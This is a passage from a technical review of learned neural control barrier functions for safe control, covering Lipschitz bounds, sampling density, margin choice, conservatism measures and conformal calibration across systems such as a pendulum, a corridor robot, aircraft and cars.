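Their systems move in discrete steps, from x to x⁺ = f(x, π(x)), where π is a controller they train together with the barrier function. They require that h never fall from one step to the next, so the derivative score becomes

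q3(x) = h(x) − h(x⁺).

This score contains no gradient, which allows them to use ReLU networks. If f has Lipschitz constant L_x in the state and L_u in the control, and π has Lipschitz constant L_π, the score has constant

L_q = L_h·(L_x + L_u·L_π + 1).

They don't need the equations of the system, only observed steps and valid bounds L_x and L_u.

Anand and Zamani test their method on an inverted pendulum, which the controller must keep within 30 degrees of upright and within a limited angular velocity. Each step lasts 0.01 seconds. They fix L_h = 2 and L_π = 22 before training and take L_x = 1.1 and L_u = 0.01. The formula then gives L_q = 4.64, but they print 4.2, which omits the controller's term. Training ended with ψ* = −0.0007637 at η = 0.00016. The correct constant requires a margin of 4.64 × 0.00016 ≈ 0.000742. The function passes with either constant, but its margin exceeds the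 correct requirement by only about 3 per cent.

Anand and Zamani fix the constants in advance, so they don't need to retrain and remeasure L as in the planar test. Training includes a penalty on ψ + L·η and succeeds when all the penalties reach their targets. If they never do, Anand and Zamani draw no conclusion about whether the system is safe.

The covering radius is tiny because the time step is short. In one step at speed v, the pendulum's state moves by 0.01·v, so h can rise by at most 0.02·v, and the margin at that state can be no larger. But the required margin, 4.64·η, does not shrink with the time step, so η can be at most about 0.0043·v, less than half the distance the state moves in a step. Where the pendulum moves slowly, the samples must be very close together. Even though this system has only two state variables, a square grid with η = 0.00016 over the whole domain, about 1.57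 units wide in each direction, has about 48 million points.

Where the pendulum is at rest, x⁺ = x and the score is zero, so no positive margin is possible. Anand and Zamani suggest removing a small neighbourhood of the resting state from the training data. If their samples covered the whole domain, their figures would mean that h rises by at least 0.00002 at every step, forever. That is impossible, because the certified pendulum never leaves a bounded domain and h is bounded there. Either they left out the states around a resting point, which they don't mention in describing the test, or one of the constants is wrong.

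The proof doesn't cover states removed from the samples, so they need a separate argument. It would be enough to show that h is non-negative one step after every removed state, because the system would then stay in the certified set even if it passed through one.

The relaxed derivative condition leaves room for a margin at a resting state well inside the certified set, but not at one on the edge, like the car at x = 0. In *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees*, Strong, Bridgeman and colleagues (2026) also add a Lipschitz error term to a discrete-time condition at each sample. They acknowledge that their method can find only sets that contract at the boundary, meaning the system moves strictly inwards from every state on the edge. A set can be safe and still fail their test if the system maps a state on its edge back onto the edge.

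### The cost in samples

Strong and colleagues describe this kind of covering argument as arguably the most popular way to get a guarantee without a separate verification loop. Its main drawback is that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

Suppose the domain is an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate (the maximum norm). With η = 0.05, each sample covers a small cube with sides of 0.1. Ten of these fit along each side, so covering the domain takes 10ⁿ samples. Halving η doubles the number along each side and multiplies the total by 2ⁿ.

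The count is higher with Euclidean distance, because the corner of a small cube is √n times as far from its centre as the middle of a face. A grid then needs about 10√n points along each side.

| State variables | η = 0.05, maximum norm | η = 0.025, maximum norm | η = 0.05, Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 400 | 225 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| 6 | 1 million | 64 million | 244 million |
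| 8 | 100 million | 25.6 billion | about 500 billion |

A larger Lipschitz constant can offset the benefit of using the maximum norm. The constant must be measured in the same norm as the distance, and for a function of n variables it can be up to √n times as large in the maximum norm as in the Euclidean norm.

Denser samples reduce the required margin. In the example with L_q = 9, reducing the derivative margin from 0.45 to 0.1 requires η to shrink by a factor of 4.5. That takes about 20 times as many samples with two state variables, and about 8,300 times as many with six. The level conditions need far fewer samples. Because L_h is only 2, a covering radius of 0.225 is enough for them if h also meets a margin just above 0.45 on the safe and unsafe samples. It therefore makes sense to use separate grids for the different conditions.

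Random samples cover a domain less evenly than a grid. With four state variables, it would take about 98,000 random draws on average for each of the 10,000 small cubes to contain at least one sample. Even then, a state could be a cube's side length, 0.1, from the nearest sample, which is twice the η of the grid. The covering radius is also random, so the guarantee holds only with some probability unless the designer measures the radius after sampling. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) bounds the radius with a chosen confidence, but the number of independent samples required still grows exponentially with the dimension.

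Robey and colleagues hope to avoid some of this growth by sampling only the states the expert visits. A driver's recorded states occupy a small part of all the positions, headings and speeds a car could have, and the covering has to fill only that part. This helps most when the behaviour has few dimensions, such as driving along a lane. If the recorded states spread out in every direction, the exponent is still n.

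Robey and colleagues' second experiment shows how quickly the proof becomes impractical. Two aircraft have to avoid each other, and their positions and headings make up a six-dimensional state. The team trained one network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons on flights from 400 random starting points, and another on flights by human players. They chose the margins (3.0 for safe samples, 0.5 for unsafe ones and 0.05 for the derivative condition) by trying combinations on a grid. With the learned functions, the aircraft avoided each other from every starting position tested. But the team report no check of the theorem's sampling conditions, which they had at least attempted in full for the planar example, so the aircraft results are evidence from simulation.

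### When the bound on L is too large

A proof that uses an upper bound on L remains correct even if the bound is much larger than the true value. However, if the bound is k times the true L, the margin must be k times as large as the true L would require. Keeping the margin the same instead means dividing η by k, which multiplies the number of samples by kⁿ.

Such excess is hard to avoid for neural networks. Robey and colleagues note that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently for all networks. The easy bound multiplies the norms of the layers' weight matrices. It assumes that every layer stretches the same input most, which is rarely the case.

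Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices can overestimate the Lipschitz constant of even a tiny network. Consider a network that passes x to one ReLU unit and −x to another, then subtracts the second output from the first. It returns x, so its true Lipschitz constant is 1, but its two weight matrices each have norm √2, which gives a bound of 2. Three copies of this network in sequence still return x, but the bound rises to 8. With six state variables, a bound eight times too large would require 8⁶, or about 262,000, times as many samples at the same margin.

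Semidefinite programming gives tighter bounds on h by accounting for the links between neurons. In 2020, Robey and colleagues knew of no general method for the gradient of h except sampling the trained network. As a result, the constant for the derivative condition, which needs the larger margin, was the less reliable one.

The formula for L_q can also overestimate the score's Lipschitz constant, even when every constant in it is exact. It adds the worst case of each term, but the steepest slope, the highest speed and the sharpest turn of the gradient may occur at different states, and the terms may cancel. In the earlier example with x' = −x, h(x) = x and κ(r) = r, the derivative score is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is zero, but the formula gives 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Bounding the Lipschitz constant of the whole score at once would avoid this, but it requires analysing the network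 and the dynamics together.

Some methods avoid the constant altogether for special classes of system, as *Monotone Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) does for monotone ones.

### When L comes from samples

A bound that is too small is worse, because the check can then pass for a function that is not valid. This may happen if the designer estimates L from data. The usual method is to sample many pairs of states, divide the difference in the function's values by the distance between the states, and keep the largest ratio. That ratio is only a lower bound on L.

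Suppose the samples lie 0.1 apart on a line, and the derivative score is −0.1 at each of them. The slope between any two samples is zero, so an estimate from these pairs gives L = 0, and the function passes with any covering radius. If the true L is 9, the score could climb to 0.35 halfway between two adjacent samples. The samples show neither the steep slope nor the violation because both occur between them. New pairs placed close together would give a better estimate, but they can still miss a narrow steep region.

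When a controller solves an optimisation problem at each step, its Lipschitz constant is often hard to derive. For this case, *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* suggests sampling pairs of points and describes the resulting estimate as a lower bound. If a bound for the controller is available, the method can instead combine it with the constants of the dynamics, and only this option supports a worst-case proof.

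Extreme value theory gives a better estimate of L. The designer collects the largest slope from each of many batches of pairs and fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to those slopes. The fitted upper end is the estimate of L, and it can lie above every slope observed. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* describes this method for its own scores, and Anand and Zamani recommend it when the constants of the dynamics are unknown. But the batches must be large enough for the theory to apply, and the estimate can still fall below the true L. A guarantee that uses it is therefore statistical, even if everything else in the proof is exact.

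This matters most for methods meant for unknown systems. Strong and colleagues assume a known Lipschitz constant, which need not be tight, and argue that this is reasonable because there are many ways to estimate one from data. Those methods may give good estimates, but finitely many observations are consistent with arbitrarily large values of L, since the system may change sharply between any two of them. The upper bound therefore has to come from something other than the data. For the pendulum, one can derive it from the length, the mass and the time step. For a car whose equations are unknown, it would have to come from physical limits such as tyre grip and braking force.

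## What a margin too small or too large does: incompleteness and conservatism

A designer who cannot use enough samples for a worst-case proof, or who has no reliable bound on L, has to pick a margin without knowing whether it is large enough. If it is too small, the trained function may fail at states between the samples. If it is too large, the function excludes states that it could have certified, or training finds no function at all.

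### What an incomplete barrier function gets wrong

Suppose a function meets every condition at every sample with margin γ. It is incomplete if the margin was too small to cover the gaps, so that some violation score is still positive at a state between the samples. The consequences depend on which score it is:

- If q2 is positive at an unsafe state, h certifies that state. The filter may steer the system into it or accept it as a place to start.
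- If q1 is positive at a state labelled safe, h rejects that state. This doesn't cause a crash, but a system that starts there has no guarantee.
- If the derivative score is positive at a certified state under every allowed control, the filter has no solution there, and near the edge the system may leave the certified set.

The conclusion in the last case depends on every allowed control failing. A positive q3 under the one control the designer tested is weaker evidence, because another control might pass.

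In this section, "incomplete" describes only a flawed function, but "complete" has two other uses in this field. A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it settles every question instead of returning "unknown". A proof method is complete if it can certify every safe system. The method of Strong and colleagues is incomplete in the second sense because it misses safe sets that do not contract at the edge, but the functions it accepts can still be valid.

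If the margin γ is smaller than the worst-case bound L·η, these failures can occur but are not certain. Training may still return a valid function, but the loss does not indicate whether the function is valid.

### A corridor with ten safe samples

A robot drives down a corridor one metre wide, and x is its distance from the left wall in metres. Positions from 0 to 1 are safe and all others are unsafe. The designer takes a sample every 0.1 metres, so there are ten safe samples, from 0.05 to 0.95, and the nearest unsafe ones are at −0.05 and 1.05. The covering radius is 0.05. If h has a slope of at most 2, the level conditions need a margin of 0.1 for a proof. (The arithmetic below leaves out the tiny constant ν.)

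The unsafe sample at 1.05 requires h(1.05) ≤ −γ. Moving inwards from there, h can rise by at most 2 per metre, so it cannot reach zero until γ/2 metres further in. The same holds at the other wall. The certified interval around the middle of the corridor is therefore at most

(1.05 − γ/2) − (−0.05 + γ/2) = 1.1 − γ

metres wide. Safe samples must also reach h ≥ γ, and a safe sample can do so only if it is at least 2γ/2 = γ metres from the nearest unsafe one.

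| Margin γ | Widest possible certified interval | Its width | Safe samples that can reach γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | −0.03 to 1.03 | 1.06 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0 to 1 | 1.0 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.8 | 6 |
| 0.45 | 0.175 to 0.825 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 1.1 | none (a single point) | 0 | 0 |

At γ = 0.04, the function may certify positions up to three centimetres inside either wall. It may also certify pockets further out. Between the unsafe samples at 1.05 and 1.15, h can rise from −0.04 to 0.06 and fall back, which makes it non-negative from 1.07 to 1.13. Every gap between unsafe samples can hold such a pocket. A robot that starts in the corridor cannot reach a pocket while the derivative condition holds, because h is negative at 1.05. But an engineer who uses h to check starting positions would accept an unsafe position in a pocket.

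The safe side has the same weakness. Between 0.05 and 0.15, h can dip below zero from 0.07 to 0.13. A zigzag with slope 2 would have all these faults and still have a training loss of zero. It would certify about 60 per cent of the space beyond the walls and only 40 per cent of the corridor.

A function that rises from each wall to the middle with a slope of 0.8 also satisfies the same margin. It equals exactly 0.04 and −0.04 at the samples next to the walls, and its sign is right everywhere. If the slope increases to 2 well inside the corridor, the proof fails because L is now 2, even though the sign is still right everywhere.

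At γ = 0.1 the widest certified interval is exactly the corridor. The pockets have shrunk to single points such as 1.1, where h could touch zero, and ν removes those. Increasing the margin further only excludes safe positions. At γ = 0.45, the robot has to stay more than 17 centimetres from each wall, although every position between the walls is safe.

Training fails at margins well below γ = 1.1, where the interval vanishes. The highest value h can take, at the middle of the corridor, is 1.1 − γ, which is below γ once γ exceeds 0.55. The limit for the samples is slightly lower because none lies exactly at the middle. The two samples nearest the middle, at 0.45 and 0.55, are half a metre from the closest unsafe sample, so no safe sample can meet its condition when γ exceeds 0.5.

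### Safe samples that have to go

In the corridor, γ = 0.1 is the largest margin at which the two conditions can both hold, because h then has to rise from −0.1 to 0.1 across the ten centimetres between neighbouring samples on either side of a wall.

Robey and colleagues show that this is a general problem. The proof requires h ≥ 0 at all states within the covering radius η of each safe sample, and h < 0 at all states within the covering radius η_N of each unsafe sample. If the samples cover both regions up to a shared border, then some safe and unsafe sample are at most η + η_N apart. Their two balls meet, so h would have to be both negative and non-negative at any state in both. No choice of margins avoids this. In terms of slope, h has to change by γ_safe + γ_unsafe over a distance of at most η + η_N, but the proof requires a slope of at most γ_safe/η near the safe sample and less than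 γ_unsafe/η_N near the unsafe one. Over distances η and η_N, these slopes allow a total change of less than γ_safe + γ_unsafe.

This is why Robey and colleagues drop the condition h ≥ γ_safe at safe samples closer than (γ_safe + γ_unsafe)/L to an unsafe one. This leaves a buffer in which training can place the zero crossing of h anywhere. The derivative condition still applies at these samples and has to hold across the buffer too. Larger margins require either a wider buffer or a steeper function, and a steeper function needs denser samples.

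We can calculate how much safe area is left uncertified in their planar example from the radii they report. The samples they kept guarantee a certified ring between radii 0.25 and 0.35, which is 30 per cent of the area on which h is valid. The learned certified ring covers 53 per cent of that area. The expert moved safely through the remaining 47 per cent, but the learned function doesn't certify it.

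### The cost of one margin for every condition

In the earlier example with L_q = 9, which has the same slope limit and covering radius as the corridor, the derivative condition needed a margin of 0.45 and the level conditions only 0.1. A uniform margin therefore has to be 0.45.

In the corridor, that choice reduces the widest certified interval from 1 metre to 0.65 metres. The designer must also drop eight of the ten safe samples. With the two that remain, the guaranteed interval is only 0.55 metres wide, from 0.225 to 0.775.

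With separate margins of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.45, the designer can certify the whole corridor. Suppose the robot can move sideways at 1 metre per second in either direction, κ(h) = h, and the domain extends half a metre beyond each wall. Let h rise from both walls with slope 2 and round off in the middle, with its gradient changing by 5 per metre. It then peaks at 0.6. Every safe sample has h ≥ 0.1, every unsafe sample has h ≤ −0.1, and moving towards the middle satisfies the derivative condition by more than 0.45 at every sample. Certifying the extra 35 centimetres requires no additional samples.

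Neighbouring safe and unsafe samples are 2η apart, so a uniform margin of γ on both sides requires h to have a slope of at least γ/η. If γ = L_q·η, that slope is L_q. Allowing a steeper h does not help, because L_q grows with the slope too. In the earlier example, L_q = 5 + 2L_h, which always exceeds L_h, so the designer can never keep every safe sample.

If the training code accepts only one margin, the designer can rescale the scores. Multiplying the derivative score by 2/9 reduces its Lipschitz constant to 2 without changing which states violate it, so a margin of 0.1 suffices for all three scores. In general, if each score is divided by its own Lipschitz constant, a uniform margin of η is enough.

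### Measuring the two errors

If the margin is too small, the learned function h can violate a condition at some states. The simplest measure of this problem is the fraction of fresh test states that violate a condition. This fraction counts a violation of 0.001 the same as one of 10, so a careful study also records the worst score found. Like a margin, the worst score depends on the scale of h unless one divides it by the Lipschitz constant.

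Many studies instead run the system and count failures. *VertexCBF* (2026), which trains neural barrier functions, defines a false-safe rate as the fraction of certified states from which simulated runs leave the region the designer allows. Such a measure can be used for any system that can be simulated, but it depends on the controller, the starting states and the length of the run, so a function can have a flaw that no run reaches.

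*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) separately measures the fraction of control decisions after which h falls faster than the barrier condition allows and the fraction after which the system has left the safe set. It separates them because h can briefly fall too fast deep inside the certified set without causing harm. At the edge, a single violation can be enough for the system to leave the set, even though the first fraction looks negligible.

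Conservatism is harder to measure because it concerns states that the function could have certified but did not. For a system with few state variables, one can compute the largest possible safe set numerically and compare the learned set with it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) does this for its running example. It reports the share of states wrongly called safe and the share wrongly called unsafe, then tests the filters in closed loop. The classical methods generally struggled. The learning-based methods found sets somewhat smaller than the true safe set, and their filters did well on both safety and progress along the course.

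Without a reference set, one can start runs from rejected states and measure the fraction that stay safe, which *VertexCBF* calls the false-unsafe rate. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that this rate can be misleading because the runs use the controller that comes with the learned barrier. A poor controller crashes from states where a better one could have kept the system safe, so the rate can be low even when the certified set is much too small.

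Frequent intervention by the filter is another sign of conservatism. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) records the share of steps at which the filter changes the proposed control by more than a small threshold. Some interventions are necessary, so this share indicates conservatism only when compared with that of an equally safe filter. In the study's pole-balancing task, the filtered controller never violated its constraint and had a return of 88.6. An unfiltered controller trained by a standard reinforcement learning algorithm had a return of 88.5 and violated the constraint at 23 per cent of steps. Over three training runs of each controller, filtering did not measurably reduce the return in this task.

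The same study counts the steps at which the filter's problem has no solution unless the program relaxes the constraint. This can happen because a large margin in the filter's constraint can demand more than the actuators can deliver. It also happens with an incomplete function, wherever the derivative condition fails. Solving the problem again with the margin removed from the constraint distinguishes the two causes. If the problem then has a solution, the margin was the cause.

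A measure of false certifications means little without a measure of mistaken rejections, and vice versa, because a function can avoid the first error by rejecting every state and the second by certifying every state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* therefore reports the false-safe rate together with an effective safe volume, the fraction of the state space that the barrier certifies and that simulated runs confirm. *VertexCBF* uses the same two measures. When a training run produces an empty certified set, its false-safe rate is undefined, so *VertexCBF* leaves that run out of the average rate but counts its volume as zero.

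A fairer comparison holds one type of error constant and compares the other. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) describes a common version called recovered volume, in which one tightens each function's threshold until its rate of false certification falls to a set value, such as one in a thousand, and then measures the volume still certified as safe.

*ConDR* (2026), a method for training value functions that err on the side of caution, makes a similar comparison with two existing methods, DeepReach and MADR, on two collision-avoidance benchmarks. It shifts every function until all of them miss the same share of unsafe states. In the benchmark with three state variables, *ConDR* then classifies a smaller volume as unsafe than the other methods do. In the one with six, its advantage is negligible, since the volumes differ by at most 0.0003 and the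 true unsafe volume is 0.0736. When the functions served as safety filters in the smaller benchmark, *ConDR* avoided all collisions without a shift. The other methods needed a shift of at least 0.03 to match this, and their filters then intervened 60 to 80 per cent more often.

### Validity against coverage

Tan, McCarthy and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to measure both errors in *Value Functions as Control Barrier Functions*. They trained networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, a system with four state variables. The controller earned one point for each step without a violation, so the learned value of a state was roughly the number of future safe steps, with later steps counting for less. Subtracting a threshold from this value gives a candidate for h.

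They then sampled states to measure coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of states that h certifies as safe (h ≥ 0). Validity is the share of states that are either uncertified, or are safe and have some control that keeps h from falling by more than a tenth in the next step. During training, validity tended to rise as coverage fell.

Part of this trade-off comes from the definitions. A state outside the certified set passes both tests automatically, so shrinking the set raises validity without improving the function, and an empty set would have a validity of 1. Because only certified states can fail, the share of them that pass is 1 − (1 − validity)/coverage, provided both fractions refer to the same sampled states. The last column here shows this share.

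| Training | Coverage | Validity | Certified states that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.767 | 0.476 | about 32% |
| Network with bounded output | 0.477 | 0.752 | about 48% |
| Plain network, extra penalty at unsafe states | 0.595 | 0.603 | about 33% |

Two thirds of the states the plain network certifies fail a test, so its high coverage doesn't count in its favor. The extra penalty raised validity from 0.476 to 0.603, but almost entirely because the network certified fewer states. Bounding the output made a real difference, and both changes together brought validity close to 1.

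Tan and colleagues also used each function to filter the actions of a random controller for 100 episodes. The functions with higher validity generally protected it better, but even with the best one, some episodes ended in a violation. They attribute this to measuring validity on samples, which gives statistical evidence, not a proof.

### Almost-barrier functions

If a few violations are unavoidable, we can find them and report how much of the boundary they occupy. In *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*, Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) define an ε-barrier function as one that has the right sign on the safe and unsafe states but may fail the derivative condition on a fraction ε of the surface h = 0. They call the failing part a leak.

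They trained such functions for neural controllers that keep a car on a track. Their loss has no margin, and the guarantee comes from a check after training. They divide the neighbourhood of the boundary into cells, compute a lower bound on the rate of change of h over each cell that the boundary crosses, and certify the cell if that bound is positive. They relabel the states that fail, return them to the training set, and resume training.

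| Simulator | Cells in the grid | Rounds of retraining | Boundary certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple car, no tyre slip | 742,500 (3 variables) | 50 | 99.05% |
| Car with tyre slip | 22,500 (2 variables) | 440 | 86.4% |
| TORCS, a racing simulator | 22,500 (2 variables) | 587 | 91.14% |

After training without a margin and before any retraining, more than half of the boundary in the second simulator was in violation, although this figure comes from a single system. At the reported 51 seconds a round, retraining took over six hours for the car with tyre slip.

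The percentages can mislead, because an uncertified cell may be harmless if the bound over it is too cautious. Certification is also slightly less than a guarantee, because Qin and colleagues estimate the car's dynamics from small simulated steps and assume that second-order effects are negligible. With tyre slip and in TORCS, the function depends only on the car's distance and angle from the track, and the missing variables come from the most similar recorded state.

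The size of a leak is also a poor guide to how often a car passes through it. Depending on its controller, a car may never approach a leak that covers 14 per cent of the boundary, or may head straight for one that covers 1 per cent. To address this, Qin and colleagues compute backwards from the leak to find the states inside the safe region from which the car could reach it within 50 time steps. They propose alerting a human driver in those states.

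Their study does not measure conservatism. The safe samples are the states the trained controller visited, and the unsafe ones are artificial states whose neighbours are mostly unvisited. A state the controller never visited may therefore count as unsafe even if a car could drive through it safely. Two other controllers left the certified set in the tests, which shows only that they drive differently.

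### Conservative training from recorded data

Margins protect states close to a sample. When all the data come from old recordings, the system may end up far from any sample, where the values of h are unreliable. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, bias the function toward treating such states as unsafe. At each safe state in the data, they sample random controls, predict where each would lead, and add a penalty that pushes down the highest values of h among the predicted states. The usual penalties, with margins, keep h high at the recorded safe states, so h falls off away from the data.

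They compared it with the same network trained without the extra penalty, and with an existing method, iDBF, which labels states as unsafe if an unlikely control leads to them. They ran the tests on two navigation tasks with a round obstacle, one using camera images, and on two simulated robots, a swimmer and a one-legged hopper, each with a speed limit. In the robot tasks, a cost of 1 means 20 steps over the limit. The navigation columns show results for a controller that imitates the recordings, and the robot columns show averages over five controllers.

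| Filter | Image task: collisions | Image task: goal reached | Swimmer: cost / reward | Hopper: cost / reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 98% | 1.49 / 0.32 | 0.74 / 0.29 |
| Without the extra penalty | 6% | 68% | 2.34 / 0.26 | 0.39 / 0.27 |
| With the extra penalty | 0% | 86% | 0.59 / 0.30 | 0.31 / 0.28 |
| iDBF | 14% | 96% | 5.1 / 0.39 | 2.23 / 0.35 |

In the image task, the pessimistic filter was both safer and less obstructive than the plain one. This could not happen if they differed only in the size of a margin on an otherwise accurate function. The plain function certified some dangerous states and rejected harmless ones, and the extra penalty evidently improved its shape. In the simpler navigation task, where the filter receives the robot's position directly, both functions prevented every collision and the success rates were almost the same (93.5 per cent without the penalty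 and 93.1 per cent with it).

In the swimmer task, the plain filter raised the average number of steps over the speed limit from about 30 to 47, while the pessimistic filter reduced it to about 12. Tabbara and Sibai offer no formal guarantee, and they call a run safe if its cost is below 1, which still allows up to 19 violations. They also chose the strength of the extra penalty separately for each trained model. The plain filter has no such setting, so the comparison somewhat favours their method.

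A filter can be useless even when the success rate is high. When iDBF filtered a simple controller that heads straight for the goal, the controller reached the goal in 94 per cent of the image runs but hit the obstacle in 80 per cent. At the other extreme, FISOR, which learns a cautious controller from the same kind of data, almost never broke the swimmer's speed limit, but its reward of −0.08 was lower than that of any filtered controller.

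Tabbara and Sibai also tested very cautious labelling. They took one step with random controls from every safe state in the data and labelled every resulting state unsafe. The swimmer's average cost rose to 6.92, more than four times its cost with no filter, although one would expect such labels to produce a filter that hardly lets the robot move. A larger network reduced the cost only to 6.63. The hopper also did worse than without a filter. The labels were contradictory because safe and unsafe samples now lay one small step apart. In the corridor, no function with a limited slope can satisfy such samples. Training with penalties produces a compromise without revealing the conflict, and here the excess caution in the data led to a worse, incomplete barrier function.

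### Margins set by hand

Most designers choose the margins by hand, running the system with a few values and keeping what works. They don't know how close such a margin is to being too small or too large, because nobody has measured L or η.

The aircraft experiment of Robey and colleagues illustrates how the ratio of the margins affects the distance the aircraft keep from each other. The margins were 3.0 for safe samples and 0.5 for unsafe ones, and the aircraft had to stay at least 0.5 units apart. The unsafe samples had separations of up to 0.55 and the safe ones of 1.5 to 2.5, so no samples fixed the sign of h in between. If h rose evenly across this gap, it would cross zero at a separation of about 0.69. With two equal margins, it would cross at about 1.03. Robey and colleagues chose the ratio by search, not to set this distance. They note that a barrier function derived by hand let the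 aircraft pass at closer range than the learned ones did, which suggests some conservatism in the learned functions, but they give no figure for it.

Tabbara and Sibai used the same margins for three tasks whose systems have four, eight and eleven state variables: 0.08 for safe samples, 0.15 for unsafe samples and 0.02 for the derivative condition. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1, distance is the largest difference in any one coordinate, and h has a Lipschitz constant of 1, a grid would need about 2,400 samples with four variables and 2 billion with eleven for a margin of 0.08 to be sufficient. The margins can therefore hardly serve the same function in all three tasks. In the simpler navigation task, they also excluded from training every state within 3 units of the obstacle's edge. With margins of 0.2 on each side, h needs a slope of only 0.13 to go from one margin to the other across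 that band, so the band's width affects how close the certified set can come to the obstacle much more than the margins do.

Safe test runs do not show whether a hand-set margin is the right size. A run without collisions could come from a margin that is just large enough, far too large, or too small only in places off the route. Reducing the margin until something fails would show where one limit is. For example, with margins against model error, *Neural Barriers* (2026) made a competing controller that adapts to unknown dynamics less conservative, and the controller violated safety.

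The more informative experiment is to retrain with a range of margins and record both errors each time. *ConDR* does this for its own margin, plotting overlap with the true set against violation of its certificate. If a larger margin reduces the certified volume but not the violations, the margin is already too large, or something other than the gaps between samples causes the violations. The designer has to repeat each setting several times because training results vary between runs. Over five runs with identical settings, Tan and colleagues' plain network had standard deviations of 0.14 in validity and 0.15 in coverage, enough to hide the effect of a modest change in the margin.

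## Choosing the margin from held-out samples

A designer can use held-out states to estimate what share of the unsampled states fails, which setting the margin by trial and error does not reveal. The designer draws fresh states that were not used in training, computes their violation scores, and applies a statistical method called conformal prediction to draw a conclusion about the unsampled states. The method needs neither a Lipschitz constant nor a covering radius, but its conclusion covers most states, not all.

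### Ranking the scores

After training, with h fixed, the designer draws N calibration samples from the domain, independently of each other and of the training data. The designer gives each sampled state one number, the highest of the violation scores that apply to it, and sorts these numbers from highest to lowest. The l-th highest is q̂.

A new state drawn in the same way is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, because all N + 1 states come from the same distribution. Its score exceeds q̂ exactly when it ranks among the top l of the N + 1, which has probability l/(N + 1). Ties can only make exceeding q̂ less likely. With 999 calibration samples and l = 10, a new state has a 1 per cent chance of scoring above the tenth-highest calibration score. In practice, the designer first picks an error rate α and then sets l to (N + 1)α, rounded down.

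If q̂ is zero or negative, a new state violates a condition with probability at most l/(N + 1). If q̂ is positive, it bounds the size of the violation at all but a small share of states, and the violation at the remaining states has no bound.

The argument uses only the ranks of N + 1 numbers, so it requires no assumptions about the network or the dynamics and does not depend on the number of state variables.

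### How many samples the guarantee takes

The 1 per cent above is an average over all possible calibration draws. A particular set of 999 states may miss a bad region, which makes q̂ too low. A designer with only one calibration set therefore needs a second number, the confidence 1 − β that the draw was not misleading.

Imagine ranking every state of the domain by its score and marking off the worst fraction ε. More than a fraction ε of the states can exceed q̂ only if fewer than l calibration samples landed in the marked part. Each sample lands there with probability ε, so the number that do is binomial, and the condition for confidence 1 − β is

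Σ C(N, i)·εⁱ·(1 − ε)^(N−i) ≤ β, summed from i = 0 to l − 1,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i samples out of N. Tayal and colleagues write the same condition as

I₁₋ε(N − l + 1, l) ≤ β,

where I is the regularised incomplete beta function. They use a result of the statistician Vladimir Vovk: over repeated calibration draws, the fraction of states scoring at most q̂ follows a Beta distribution with parameters N + 1 − l and l. The left-hand side is the probability that this fraction falls below 1 − ε.

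In the simplest case, l = 1, q̂ is the highest calibration score and the condition becomes

(1 − ε)^N ≤ β.

For ε = β = 0.001, this requires N = 6,905 samples in any dimension. The grid described earlier needed 100 million samples for eight state variables at a covering radius of 0.05.

The number of samples required depends much more on the violation level ε than on the confidence parameter β. Lowering β from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the count, to 13,809. Reducing ε to a tenth of its value, with β kept at one in a thousand, multiplies the count by ten, to 69,075.

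If l is greater than 1, the designer can allow a few violations among the calibration samples and still conclude that at most a fraction ε of the states fail.

| Violations found | Samples needed for ε = β = 0.001 | Share of samples in violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,905 | 0 |
| 1 | about 9,230 | 0.011% |
| 4 | about 14,790 | 0.027% |
| 9 | about 22,650 | 0.040% |

With a million samples, the designer could tolerate about 900 violations, or 0.09 per cent, so α comes close to ε as N grows. With few samples, α has to be far smaller than ε. In one version of their experiments, Tayal and colleagues use 300,000 calibration samples, with ε = 0.0001 and β = 10⁻¹⁰. At those settings, q̂ can be no lower than the third-highest score.

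### From a quantile to a margin

CP-NCBF, a method by Tayal and colleagues, uses q̂ as the margin. The designer trains a network with no margin and calibrates it. If q̂ is positive, the designer sets γ = q̂ and trains again, repeating the cycle until the new network's own q̂ is zero. The reasoning is that if h misses its conditions by at most q̂ at nearly all unseen states, requiring an extra q̂ at the training samples should be enough for h to meet its conditions at those states.

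Their formula sets a score to zero at states where its condition does not apply. No state is both safe and unsafe, so at least one of the three scores is always zero and their maximum is never negative. The best possible q̂ is therefore 0, even if the function satisfies every condition with a margin. Taking the maximum only over the conditions that apply, as above, allows q̂ to be negative, and its absolute value is then the margin the function achieves on all but a fraction ε of the states.

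Tayal and colleagues tested the method on three systems.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Training samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ground vehicle and a fixed obstacle | 3 | one, 64 neurons | 20,000 |
| Flying vehicle inside a fence | 6 | two, 128 neurons each | 20,000 |
| Four-legged robot and a moving obstacle | 8 | two, 128 neurons each | 50,000 |

The robot's eight variables are its position and heading, and the obstacle's position, velocity and radius. The researchers trained one function for the robot at a safety level of 99.5 per cent (ε = 0.005) and another at 99.9 per cent (ε = 0.001). For the flying vehicle, they compared safety levels of 99.5 and 99.99 per cent.

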